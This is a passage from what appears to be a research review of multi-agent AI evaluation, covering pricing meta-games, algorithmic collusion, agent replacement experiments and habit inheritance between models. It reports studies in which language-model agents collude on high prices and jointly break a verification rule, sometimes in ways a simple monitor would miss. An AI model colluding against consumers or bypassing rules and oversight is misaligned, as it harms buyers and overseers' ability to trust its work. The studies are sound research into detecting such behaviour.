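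In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO started from rock alone, it would find paper, put all the weight on paper, and then find scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third, and no new policy can beat it. A simpler rule that trained only against the latest policy would cycle through the three forever.

Analysts can also use PSRO to check an equilibrium found by other means. If one more round of training produces a policy that earns more against σ than σ earns against itself, the original list was missing an important policy. If training finds no such policy, that is weaker evidence that the list was complete, because one may still exist.

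Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained only against an equilibrium can overfit to it. They may do badly against opponents that the equilibrium leaves out, and real operators sometimes use such agents anyway. The researchers' compromise was to guarantee every policy on the list a small minimum weight. This makes the mixture a slightly worse equilibrium and a more useful set of training partners. (Archives of past rivals with equal weights go further in the same direction.)

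### Pricing agents with three months to adapt

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion between pricing agents that had trained together. But a seller who installs a pretrained agent needs to know how it will do against an unfamiliar rival over the next few months. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied the choice of agent as a meta-game, using the same kind of two-seller market with 15 possible prices.

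They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners until the agents' policies stopped changing, which produced 1,000 policies. They then sorted the policies by cooperativeness, measured by how much each earned with its training partner, and by robustness, measured by how much each earned against an opponent that played the best response to it. "Less collusive" policies were in the bottom third for cooperativeness and the middle third for robustness. "Naively collusive" policies were in the top third for cooperativeness but the bottom third for robustness, so they were easy to exploit. "Robustly collusive" policies were in the top third for both.

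Nine of the ten strategies in the meta-game combined one of these categories with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. The tenth began with random estimates and learned at the fastest rate. Each strategy was thus a policy together with its update rule. To fill in the matrix, Luo and colleagues drew one policy from each category and ran every pairing from 100 starting points, then repeated the procedure 40 times with new draws. They never paired a policy with itself or its training partner, so no pair could rely on having learned together. Each game lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months for a seller that reprices every 15 minutes.

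These were the equilibria, with "fast" standing for a learning rate of 0.5 and "slow" for 0.005:

| Costs | Rounds | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (pure) | 10,000 | Both sellers naively collusive and fast |
| 1 and 1 (mixed) | 10,000 | 49% naively collusive and fast, 51% robustly collusive at various speeds |
| 1 and 1 (mixed) | 3,000 | 83% robustly collusive and slow, 17% less collusive and fast |
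| 1 and 0.8 (mixed) | 10,000 | High-cost seller: 76% robustly and 24% naively collusive, all slow. Low-cost seller: less collusive, 91% slow and 9% fast |

With equal costs of 1, the pure equilibrium reached about 70% on the Collusion Index and the mixed one about 50%. Sellers who chose their agents selfishly could therefore still end up charging prices well above the competitive level. Those figures come from a running average over 100 rounds, and the sellers earned less over the game as a whole. Average profits in the payoff matrix were 0.28 at the pure equilibrium and about 0.26 at the mixed one, or roughly 50% and 35% on the index. Sellers presumably earned less while their agents were adjusting to each other.

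With only 3,000 rounds, or about a month, the equilibrium moved towards robust policies that hardly adapt, and the index over the whole game was only about 20%. Collusion also declined when both sellers' costs fell to 0.8, because undercutting became more profitable.

When one seller's costs were 1 and the other's were 0.8, the low-cost seller's best choice was to price competitively and hardly adapt. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists in this case. Collusion persisted despite an even larger cost difference in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but their sellers could not switch to a more profitable algorithm. Luo and colleagues' equilibrium strategies still earned about 0.19 and 0.36 per round, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 under competition and 0.30 and 0.44 under monopoly, so more than a quarter of the possible gain over competition remained. Because these averages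 include the early rounds, they don't show whether any of the gain was left by the end.

A further meta-game varied how optimistic the agents' initial profit estimates were. An agent with high estimates soon tries other prices because its profits fall short of them, while one with lower estimates tends to keep its current price. The naively collusive fast learner with optimistic estimates scored highest against an even mix of all 12 strategies, so a tester who weighted them equally would have recommended it. It was the wrong choice for that market because the equilibrium consisted of robust strategies that exploited it, giving it an equilibrium regret of 0.010, about 9% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

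### Other algorithms in the same market

The Q-learning results do not fully carry over to other algorithms. Luo and colleagues ran the same analysis on UCB (upper confidence bound), which chooses the price with the highest sum of average profit so far and a bonus that is larger for rarely tried prices. UCB agents were easier to exploit than Q-learners but colluded more, earning about 0.30 each at equilibrium, or nearly 70% on the index over the whole game.

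The researchers then added one Q-learning strategy to the UCB list, the one that began with random estimates. It had been among the weaker options in the Q-learning meta-game, where most of the pretrained strategies could exploit it. Among the UCB agents, it received 48% of the weight in the mixed equilibrium. A strategy's low score in one population is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another, even in the same market.

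To test language models, the researchers gave GPT5-mini a history of earlier play and sometimes a line of strategic advice. The market had only four prices, and the games lasted 50 rounds. Two of the six versions in the meta-game made up the equilibrium. One had a history of play against tit-for-tat, plus advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had a history of play against a robustly collusive Q-learning policy and no advice. These two versions earned between 0.29 and 0.31 per round against themselves and each other, or roughly 60% to 75% on the index.

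A version with no history and no advice usually charged the competitive price. Its equilibrium regret was 0.059, about half the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The history wasn't enough by itself. A third version had a history against the same kind of collusive Q-learner and advice to keep its strategy profitable against a best-responding rival. Its regret was 0.047. The agent trained on tit-for-tat could also restore high prices after a long spell of competition by repeatedly raising its price until certain rivals followed. A seller could write a history like this into its agent's prompt without contacting a competitor.

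### When designers start from scratch

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski et al., 2025) reports a much less worrying result from another pricing meta-game. Two designers each chose a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate (how often it tries a random price) and discount factor (the weight it puts on future profit). Each setting had ten possible values, so each designer had 1,000 options. The algorithms competed for 40,000 rounds without pretraining, and each designer's payoff was the average profit over all those rounds.

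The meta-game had a single pure equilibrium, in which both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices were noisy because each algorithm picked a price at random more than a quarter of the time, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues argue that the steady high prices in earlier studies require "orchestration", meaning that the designers choose their settings jointly. They suggest that regulators look for orchestration by comparing market prices with those that algorithms with the equilibrium settings would charge.

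The two meta-games differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap:

- **Training.** Luo and colleagues' sellers could choose policies that had already learned to collude, at no cost. Carissimo and colleagues' algorithms had to learn during the scored rounds, so every experiment with a price cost them money.
- **The market.** In the market that Carissimo and colleagues used, the cheaper seller gets every customer. In Luo and colleagues' market, customers differ in their tastes and a small price cut wins only some of them, so undercutting is less tempting.
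- **Memory and noise.** Carissimo and colleagues' algorithms saw only the rival's last price, and their exploration never faded. Random prices more than a quarter of the time would disrupt almost any pattern of cooperation and retaliation.

Nobody has yet changed these one at a time, but free pretraining is probably a large part of the explanation. Free pretraining also weakens the argument about orchestration. A firm can simulate both sellers itself, select a policy that colludes robustly, and deploy it without any agreement with its rival. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this can be profitable if the rival has similar costs and has done the same.

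Carissimo and colleagues conclude that a competing designer wouldn't choose to reduce exploration gradually, as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did. The evidence for this is also weaker than they suggest, because their grid contained only constant exploration rates. A designer who explored heavily for the first 5,000 rounds and then stopped might well have earned more than one who kept picking random prices to the end.

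### Users who copy successful users

Most people who use AI agents are more likely to switch to one they hear is working well for a friend than to compute an equilibrium. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copy others in this way.

Each user had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, with instructions to be either collective or selfish. Each model wrote a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a short program that played the game in its place. The researchers collected 512 programs for every combination of model, instruction and game. A program could respond to what other players did, but its rules never changed.

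All three games reward players for letting others do the work. In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units only if at least half contribute. In the third game, players draw on a shared resource, such as a forest, that collapses if too many of them take too much.

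In every generation, each user played four games of 20 rounds in randomly drawn groups. The user then compared results with one other random user and copied that user's model and instruction with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other user earned on a scale from 0 to 1. Users also occasionally switched at random, so no combination of model and instruction disappeared for good. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and Willis and colleagues averaged the last 100 generations across 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled between the lowest and highest possible totals.

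| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish agents took over in all three games. Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. The researchers suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some, by chance, contain only collective agents and do well enough that others copy them.

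The payoffs could also explain the public goods result. A player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n of it in a group of n, and so loses half a unit in a group of 4 and 0.97 units in a group of 64. Because the incentive changed along with the group size, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Group size also affected agents' performance before any imitation. In the shared-resource game, Gemini's agents did well in groups of four whatever their instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only about half of the possible welfare even when every agent had collective instructions, a problem that tests in groups of four would have missed.

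The copying rule only weakly favors higher earners. Even if one user earned the maximum and the other the minimum, the higher earner would still copy the lower earner 27% of the time. The exact shares depend on how strong this selection is, but larger groups also carried a greater risk of poor outcomes at the other strengths the researchers tried. They say the results show where imitation leads and are not a forecast, since real users have brand loyalties and switching costs. The simulation also leaves out new releases. Over 2,000 rounds of copying, a real provider would surely have replaced GPT-5.4 Mini, which might have raised or lowered the collective share.

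### What goes into the matrix

Zero regret means only that a strategy is a best response among those on the list, and changing the list can change the result. When Luo and colleagues tested naively and robustly collusive Q-learners with learning rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the naively collusive strategy with a rate of 0.5 was no longer part of any equilibrium, although it had been the pure equilibrium in the original meta-game. The new equilibrium mixture was 60% robustly collusive with a rate of 0.5 and 40% robustly collusive with a rate of 0.3, and reached an index of about 40%.

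The original equilibrium held by only a small margin. Against a naively collusive fast learner, four of the other nine strategies also earned 0.28 to two decimal places. The researchers reasonably conclude that some collusion survives changes in the learning rate. But the earlier "best" agent was no longer the best, and an operator who had installed it would have lost profit equal to about 3% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

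Even a fixed list of strategies can have several equilibria. In the original pricing meta-game, a regulator could report collusion of 70% or 50%, depending on which equilibrium it chose. Analysts often pick the mixture with the most even weights, which gives everyone the same answer but doesn't predict where real sellers would end up. The equilibrium also assumes that each player knows the payoffs, including, in the meta-game with unequal costs, the other seller's cost per unit.

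The computation needed also grows quickly with the number of players. For n players with K strategies each, the full table has Kⁿ entries, so ten strategies need 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. If the players are interchangeable, 55 and 2,002 are enough. Carissimo and colleagues ran a million combinations 40 times each, at about ten seconds a run. This would have taken 4,630 days on one processor, but they finished in a week by running many at once.

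Each entry takes far more computation when the agents are language models. Luo and colleagues' six versions form 21 pairings, and 40 runs of 50 rounds per pairing, with two agents, come to 84,000 model calls. Testing all 24 available versions would have taken 1.2 million. Having each model write a program, as Willis and colleagues did, avoids nearly all of these calls, but it can't capture an agent that revises its strategy halfway through a negotiation.

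Updating a matrix takes fewer calls than building one, provided the old entries remain valid. Adding one new version to a list of 24 requires 25 new pairings, or 100,000 calls at the same rate. If all the agents run on one hosted model and the provider withdraws it, the analyst has to start again. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with an earlier experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, which had found that language models collude without any history of play. Using similar prompts and newer models, Luo and colleagues found mostly competitive prices, but they could not rerun the old models to find out why because those had been withdrawn.

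## Experiments that replace a counterpart midway

When an operator replaces an agent, the counterparts keep the policies, notes and habits they formed while dealing with the old one. A replacement experiment measures what they do next, whereas a meta-game matrix usually treats each pairing as a first meeting.

The experimenter lets two agents interact until some behaviour has formed, such as charging high prices, and saves the state of both. One copy of the run continues with the same two agents. In another copy, a newcomer takes over from one of them. If h is the history up to that point, c the old counterpart and c′ the newcomer, the effect on the remaining agent's score is

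J(π, c′ | h) − J(π, c | h).

Both copies share h, so the comparison doesn't depend on how the behaviour first arose. If high prices return after a swap, the remaining agent may have brought them back, or any two agents in that market might have arrived at them. A third copy, in which both agents start afresh, helps distinguish these explanations.

The experimenter must also decide whether to let the remaining agent keep learning after the swap. Studies of pricing algorithms appear to disagree mostly because they made this choice differently.

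### Pricing algorithms with a new rival

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn took pricing algorithms that had learned to collude and tested them outside their training environment. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices tended towards the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes a fuller version of the study, which used Calvano and colleagues' market with 20 possible prices. In that version, prices returned to competitive levels, on average, even when the paired algorithms' training had differed only in its random numbers.

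Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this test on a large scale with the original 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each, froze them, and randomly formed 2,000 new pairs of sellers from different training runs. Their version of the Collusion Index, which uses prices instead of profits, averaged 67% for the original pairs and 13% for the new ones. This corresponds to a fall in price from about 1.78 to 1.53, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. About 7% of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price.

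Even two sellers that had both settled on the same high price in training did no better, with an index of 14%.

The reason is that, as exploration faded during training, each pair kept visiting the few table entries near its usual prices. The other entries stayed close to their initial values or reflected only a handful of trials. This did little harm as long as the partners stayed together. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 combinations of starting prices eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. But that return depended on both sellers' moves. A new rival makes different moves, so the new pair reaches states for which neither seller has learned a sensible price.

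Tests on the same frozen policies cast doubt on whether these sellers punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a period, the rival cut its own price in 1,013 of the pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But when they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the pairs. The rivals could in theory be retaliating against any departure from the usual price. A simpler explanation is that these pairs return to their usual prices after any disturbance and happen to charge lower prices along the way.

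The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so in that sense the response does deter it. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible policy against each frozen partner, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's learned policy. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain was still 10.4%. A newcomer that had studied the remaining seller could therefore earn more than the agent it replaced.

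The remaining seller also tends to undercut a cooperative newcomer. In one test, the new rival was a script that started with a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if the other seller undercut it. Within four periods, 77% of the trained sellers had undercut it.

### How collusion returns

Calvano and colleagues had already given their algorithms new rivals, but let the algorithms keep learning. The profit-based index first fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose over roughly 40,000 periods to somewhat below its original level. This recovery took less than a tenth of the original training time, even though the algorithms no longer tried random prices. Eschenbaum and Zahn likewise found that further learning restores collusion, but only in the environment where it takes place, so the next change breaks it again.

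The two sets of results are compatible, because almost nothing useful carries over when a frozen seller meets a new rival, but a seller that keeps learning can rebuild coordination. Whether the rebuilding matters depends on how often sellers change prices and how often they change algorithms. Forty thousand periods take 28 days at one price a minute but more than four and a half years at one price an hour, by which time a real seller would probably have replaced its algorithm again.

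The fragility of collusion also depends on what an algorithm can observe. When each seller in the 20-price experiments could see only its own last price, collusion survived the change of rival. A seller that can't see its rival's prices has less opportunity to fit its policy to them. Firms that wanted collusion to survive replacements could therefore choose this simpler design, so a tester shouldn't assume every pricing algorithm will behave like the standard Q-learner.

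### Mixed markets with language models

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) put language models into the same market. Their main agent ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It received up to 100 past periods of its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices, but not the demand formula. The researchers told "patient" agents to value future profits and "short-sighted" agents to care only about the current period. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

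| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient 32B agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient 32B agent and patient 14B agent | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient and short-sighted 32B agents | 1.62 | 10% |
| Patient 32B agent and learning Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient 32B agent and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |

The smaller model hardly changed the final price, but the sellers took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually came to follow it.

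The same sellers took part throughout each run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one member of an established pair of language models is replaced. It does test replacement for the Q-learners, because each had trained with another Q-learner until its policy settled and then met a language model.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learners can't interpret the cooperative signals in a language model's prices. But the frozen Q-learners in the Brazilian experiment did about as badly with unfamiliar Q-learners, at an average price of 1.53, so the change of partner alone may explain the result. The runs with a learning Q-learner also lasted only 1,000 periods, a fortieth of the time that collusion took to return between Q-learners, so they can't rule out a later recovery.

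The last two rows of the table aren't quite comparable with the others either. Those sellers never settled, so the researchers reported the lower of the two prices in the final period instead of the average.

A newcomer can also join a market without replacing anyone. Patient agents charged an average of 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and conclude that the five-seller price, about 3% higher, is barely above it. By their own demand formula, though, the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31, so the agents' price was about 15% too high. Adding a fourth and fifth seller still reduced the markup from its peak with three, but didn't eliminate it.

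*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the same kind of price competition and found no significant overall difference in collusion between mixed and single-model markets, which is further reason to doubt that variety alone prevents it. Only markets with one firm per model were less collusive than the average single-model market. Within mixed markets, the more a model tended to raise prices, the less it earned. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A seller that replaced its model might therefore barely change the market price but lose profit to its rivals.

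### Saving a history and branching from it

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) replaced language-model agents after they had formed a habit together. The experiment used a task from an earlier study by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each examine a different Python function and decide whether it contains a bug, then exchange evidence and accept or reject each other's work.

Under the rules, an agent may accept its partner's work only if it has received the partner's complete log, a record of every tool the partner used. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent may send only two messages of up to 200 characters each, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, the pair earns more by accepting, since most of the work is correct. Each agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right and another 10 if its partner's verdict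 on its own work is right.

Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. This is a broad use of the word, since accepting good work based on a summary is a reasonable response to an impossible rule. The task is useful because new agents reliably start by rejecting, so if an agent still accepts after the experimenter changes the conditions, its earlier experience is the likely cause.

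The experiment used three lighter models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each pair consisted of two copies of one model, and both remembered everything from earlier episodes. Cahyono ran each pair with the reward in place until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the full transcript. This produced 15 histories for each model, 45 in all.

Each test resumed these histories with one thing changed and usually ran for five more episodes. There were 1,325 runs, including the comparison groups. Each history served as its own control, so a pair that colluded unusually readily did so in every version of the test.

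The first tests kept both agents and changed the reward. These are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

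Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of their 150 episodes per model. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion but not to maintain it, at least for five episodes.

The penalty result is weaker evidence than it seems, because mutual acceptance remained profitable. If both agents' work was correct, accepting together earned each agent 20 points, or 10 after the penalty for accepting without the full log, while rejecting earned them nothing. A penalty of 30 points would have better tested whether the agents respond to losses.

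Cahyono also tested whether the agents were just repeating their earlier verdicts. The histories in this test stopped before the first mutual acceptance, so they consisted mostly of rejections made under the old rule. The rule then changed to allow verdicts based on summaries. If the agents had been repeating themselves, they would have kept rejecting, but 88 of the first 90 verdicts under the new rule were acceptances.

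### Replacing one of the agents

Cahyono replaced an agent by erasing its memory and leaving its partner's memory intact. The new agent kept the old one's name, and neither it nor its partner learned of the change.

When the reward stopped at the same time as the replacement, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomers never did, so the pairs stopped colluding. A monitor that counted only mutual acceptances would have reported full success, even though the remaining agent was still breaking the rule in most of its verdicts.

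The newcomers did have some influence. With their former partners, GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88% of the time and Gemini agents 100%. But telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made almost no difference. They accepted 106 of 146 times with the notice and 107 of 146 times without it, or about 73% in both cases.

While the reward was still in place, newcomers began to accept too, and many pairs colluded again. Cahyono also tried newcomers that ran on a different model. The table shows how many pairs reached two mutual acceptances within five episodes. The figures in brackets are for pairs of the same models in which *both* agents started with empty memories.

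| Remaining agent | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 50% (13%) | 80% (33%) | 40% (7%) |
| DeepSeek | 93% (60%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (80%) |
| Gemini | 47% (13%) | 100% (60%) | 87% (27%) |

Across the six combinations of different models, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of the 90 runs in which neither agent remembered anything. The remaining agent's memory made collusion considerably more likely, but the reward alone could produce it in many cases. DeepSeek agents learn to accept quickly regardless of their partner, so adding one as the newcomer was the least effective way to stop collusion.

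Part of the faster return is simple arithmetic. When one agent already accepts most of the time, the pair mainly needs the other to accept, which can happen without either persuading the other. With GPT-6-Luna as both agents, the remaining agent accepted 75% of the time and the newcomer 40%. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept in 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of episodes, and the observed rate was 33%. In a fresh pair, each agent accepted 31% of the time, so the same calculation gives 0.31 × 0.31 = 10%, and the observed rate was 12%.

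Gemini newcomers, by contrast, accepted in 49% of their verdicts when paired with a remaining agent and in only 22% in fresh pairs, so the remaining agents probably did influence them.

### Erasing parts of the memory

Since erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, something in the transcripts must have sustained it. To find out what, Cahyono stopped the reward without notice and deleted different parts of both transcripts. These are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

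| Deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No single part of the transcript was essential for all three models. Deleting the messages was enough to stop the collusion for GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek, which apparently could recover the habit from what remained. For Gemini, the effect depended on how the collusion began. Without the messages, collusion continued in 22 of 23 episodes if the agents had explicitly agreed to accept summaries, but in only 11 of 50 if one of them had quietly relaxed the rule. The explicit agreements probably also appeared elsewhere in the transcript, such as in the reasons for later verdicts.

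A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories varied how many past episodes the agents could remember. When they could remember only the last two, collusion ended at once. When they could remember five, it continued in 6 of the next 25 episodes and then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With the full transcript, it continued in 18 of the first 25 episodes and 18 of the next 25. Remembering unrewarded collusion wasn't enough to keep the agents colluding, so an agent that automatically discards old records might stop without any intervention.

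Making the rule possible to follow worked without erasing the agents' memories. Cahyono removed the character limit, told the agents they could send complete logs, and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models, compared with none when the agents had no memories. The agents had learned to do without logs when they couldn't get them, but they used them once they were available.

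Other tests suggest that the habit was narrow, at least in GPT-6-Luna. When an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived, none of the agents lied to protect their partners, even though telling the truth meant the partner lost 10 points. The agents accepted work in only 2 of the 27 cases where the partner had admitted it might be wrong. On this evidence, an operator who discovered one broken rule would have little reason to assume that the agents were breaking others.

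### A new model with an old history

Cahyono gave every newcomer an empty memory. When operators upgrade an agent, though, they usually change the model and keep the agent's records. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of replacement in single agents that carried out long sequences of related tasks, such as buying compatible products within a budget, planning a trip or searching the web.

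A source model, X, completed the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a sequence. A recipient model, Y, then took over with X's full history, including its reasoning, actions and results. In the comparison run, Y completed the whole sequence itself. The three model pairs were a small and a larger Qwen model, the small Qwen and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the larger Qwen and Gemma-4-31B.

To measure how far a recipient adopted the source's habits, they counted features such as the number of words in a product search. Let v_X and v_Y be a feature's average when each model works from its own history, and v_X→Y its average when Y works from X's history. The behavioural shift is

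shift = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y).

A shift of 0 means Y behaves as usual, and a shift of 1 means it behaves like X. For example, if X's searches average 12 words and Y's usually average 4, but Y's average 10 after it inherits X's history, the shift is (10 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.75.

Each Qwen model took on habits from the other's history. In the shopping tasks, the larger model normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the small one, but when it continued from the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model did. The small model picked up more of these habits when it continued from the larger model's history. Shifts also occurred between the larger Qwen and Gemma, which are closer in ability, but these shifts were weaker in web search, where long documents fill most of the history.

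Inherited histories affected results too. When model Y inherited model X's history, the change in Y's score correlated at 0.93 with the gap between the two models' usual scores (X's minus Y's). In shopping, for instance, the larger Qwen usually scored nearly 50 percentage points more than the small one, and the small model gained about 35 points when it inherited the larger one's history.

A better model leaves behind more correct purchases and plans, which would help any successor. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures. The effects were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91.

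These correlations overstate how closely the gap and the gain are related, because both subtract Y's usual score. If Y happens to score badly on its own, both look larger. Even if the three underlying scores were unrelated, with equal spread, this would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The observed 0.93 is well above that, and the changes in behaviour also suggest a relationship, but the correlation doesn't measure how much of the gap a recipient closes.

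### Editing the history before a swap

The researchers tried two ways of limiting inherited habits. One deleted the source model's reasoning and kept its actions and results. The other replaced each past session with a summary. Both made recipients behave less like the source, but the effect on performance depended on which model was stronger. These are the average percentages of remaining tasks that the recipients completed:

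| Swap | Full history | Reasoning deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen to larger Qwen | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Small Qwen to DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Larger Qwen to small Qwen | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek to small Qwen | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

A stronger model did best with summaries of a weaker model's work, but still did worse than when it handled all the sessions itself. A weaker model did best with the full history, and editing that history roughly halved its score. The edits may have removed useful facts as well as good habits, so the experiment doesn't show which loss mattered more.

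Choi and colleagues turned this into a rule, called DASH, for agents that switch models repeatedly. When a stronger model takes over, DASH summarises the sessions that the weaker model handled and leaves the stronger model's own sessions intact. When a weaker model takes over, it leaves the history unchanged. In shopping and travel planning, DASH generally worked better than always passing on the full history or summarising all of it at each upgrade.

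Knowing which model a counterpart runs on may not be enough to reproduce its behaviour in a test. Suppose a seller upgrades its agent's model but keeps two years of negotiation records. A buyer who tests against the new model with an empty memory may find it much tougher than the old one, while the seller's actual agent still bargains partly in the old style. To reproduce that agent, the buyer would need a similar history as well as the right model.

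Replacement is harder in systems where agents communicate by passing a model's internal numerical states through a trained interface instead of sending text. In a pilot study for *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), this method raised one small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 0.5% to 12%. Accuracy fell to 0.67% when the researchers replaced the sending model but kept the old interface. On a second task, choosing actions in a simulated household, the benefit disappeared entirely. To address this, the researchers route all communication through one fixed model with a separate interface on each side, so replacing a model requires at most a new interface on that model's side.

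### Fitted policies and stored habits

Q-learners seem to lose their collusion when they meet a new partner, whereas language models seem to take it with them. The way they store experience explains part of this. A Q-learner's table contains profit estimates that depend on how one particular rival responds, and nothing in the table records why a price worked. A language model's transcript contains statements such as "a summary is enough evidence", which can guide its decisions with any partner. (The interfaces in the LatBridge pilot resemble the Q-learner's table, since training fitted them to one pair of models.)

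But the two sets of experiments agree more than this contrast suggests. After a swap, frozen Q-learners lost most of their joint behaviour, and unrewarded language models lost all of it. The behaviour returned in many cases when the Q-learners could learn and when the language models still received rewards. The two differed most in speed. The language models often needed fewer than five episodes to recover the behaviour, while the Q-learners needed tens of thousands of periods.

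The tasks also differ in whether agents have to coordinate. An agent can accept unverified work whatever its partner does, but a high price is profitable only if the rival charges one too. Cahyono also tested five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents in a pricing market, and three pairs reached collusive prices. When both sellers stayed, their prices remained in the collusive range for all of the next 30 periods. Both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 periods after one seller lost its memory, and in 1 of 30 after both sellers lost theirs.

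Language models can therefore lose coordination after a swap, much as Q-learners do, but the pilot is too small to be conclusive. Competition didn't return in the pilot because new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller ended the collusive pattern by making prices too high. The new sellers had no guarantee of low regret, so the theorem about a single no-regret seller doesn't apply to them. A better comparison would put language models and Q-learners in the same market, with newcomers starting at competitive prices.

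It is unclear how far the findings on language models extend to other kinds of work. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono replaced the code-checking tasks with database searches. The remaining agent again kept accepting after a swap, in 25 of 50 verdicts, while the newcomer never did. But when the agents were told that the reward had stopped, they colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the code tasks. Some habits may therefore weaken when agents are simply told that the reward has stopped.

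The 45 histories probably make the habit look stronger than it usually is, because they all came from pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that took longer, or never colluded, might have abandoned the habit more easily. The three models are also relatively light, and a stronger model might be better at noticing that the reason for an old habit is gone.

Choi and colleagues showed that a new model can pick up a weaker model's habits when it inherits that model's history, but their agents worked alone. Neither they nor Cahyono tested whether collusion survives when one of the colluding agents gets a new model but keeps its memory. It might well survive, since the collusive habit depended on the transcript and new models partly adopted the habits in the transcripts they inherited. This would be easy to check by resuming each saved history with a different model for one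 agent and nothing deleted.

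## Contests and shared environments followed for months

People in a public contest decide for themselves when to play, what to try and whether to come back, whereas in a replacement experiment the researcher chooses the newcomer and when it arrives. Without that control, causes are harder to establish, but the system is exposed to strategies that its developers might never have thought to test.

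### Four days of public Dota 2 matches

In the video game Dota 2, two five-player teams each defend a base and try to destroy the other's. OpenAI Five learned the game over ten months. It played 80% of its training games against its own latest version and the rest against older ones. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI (2019) then let anyone play against it from 18 to 21 April, to find out whether people could reliably beat it.

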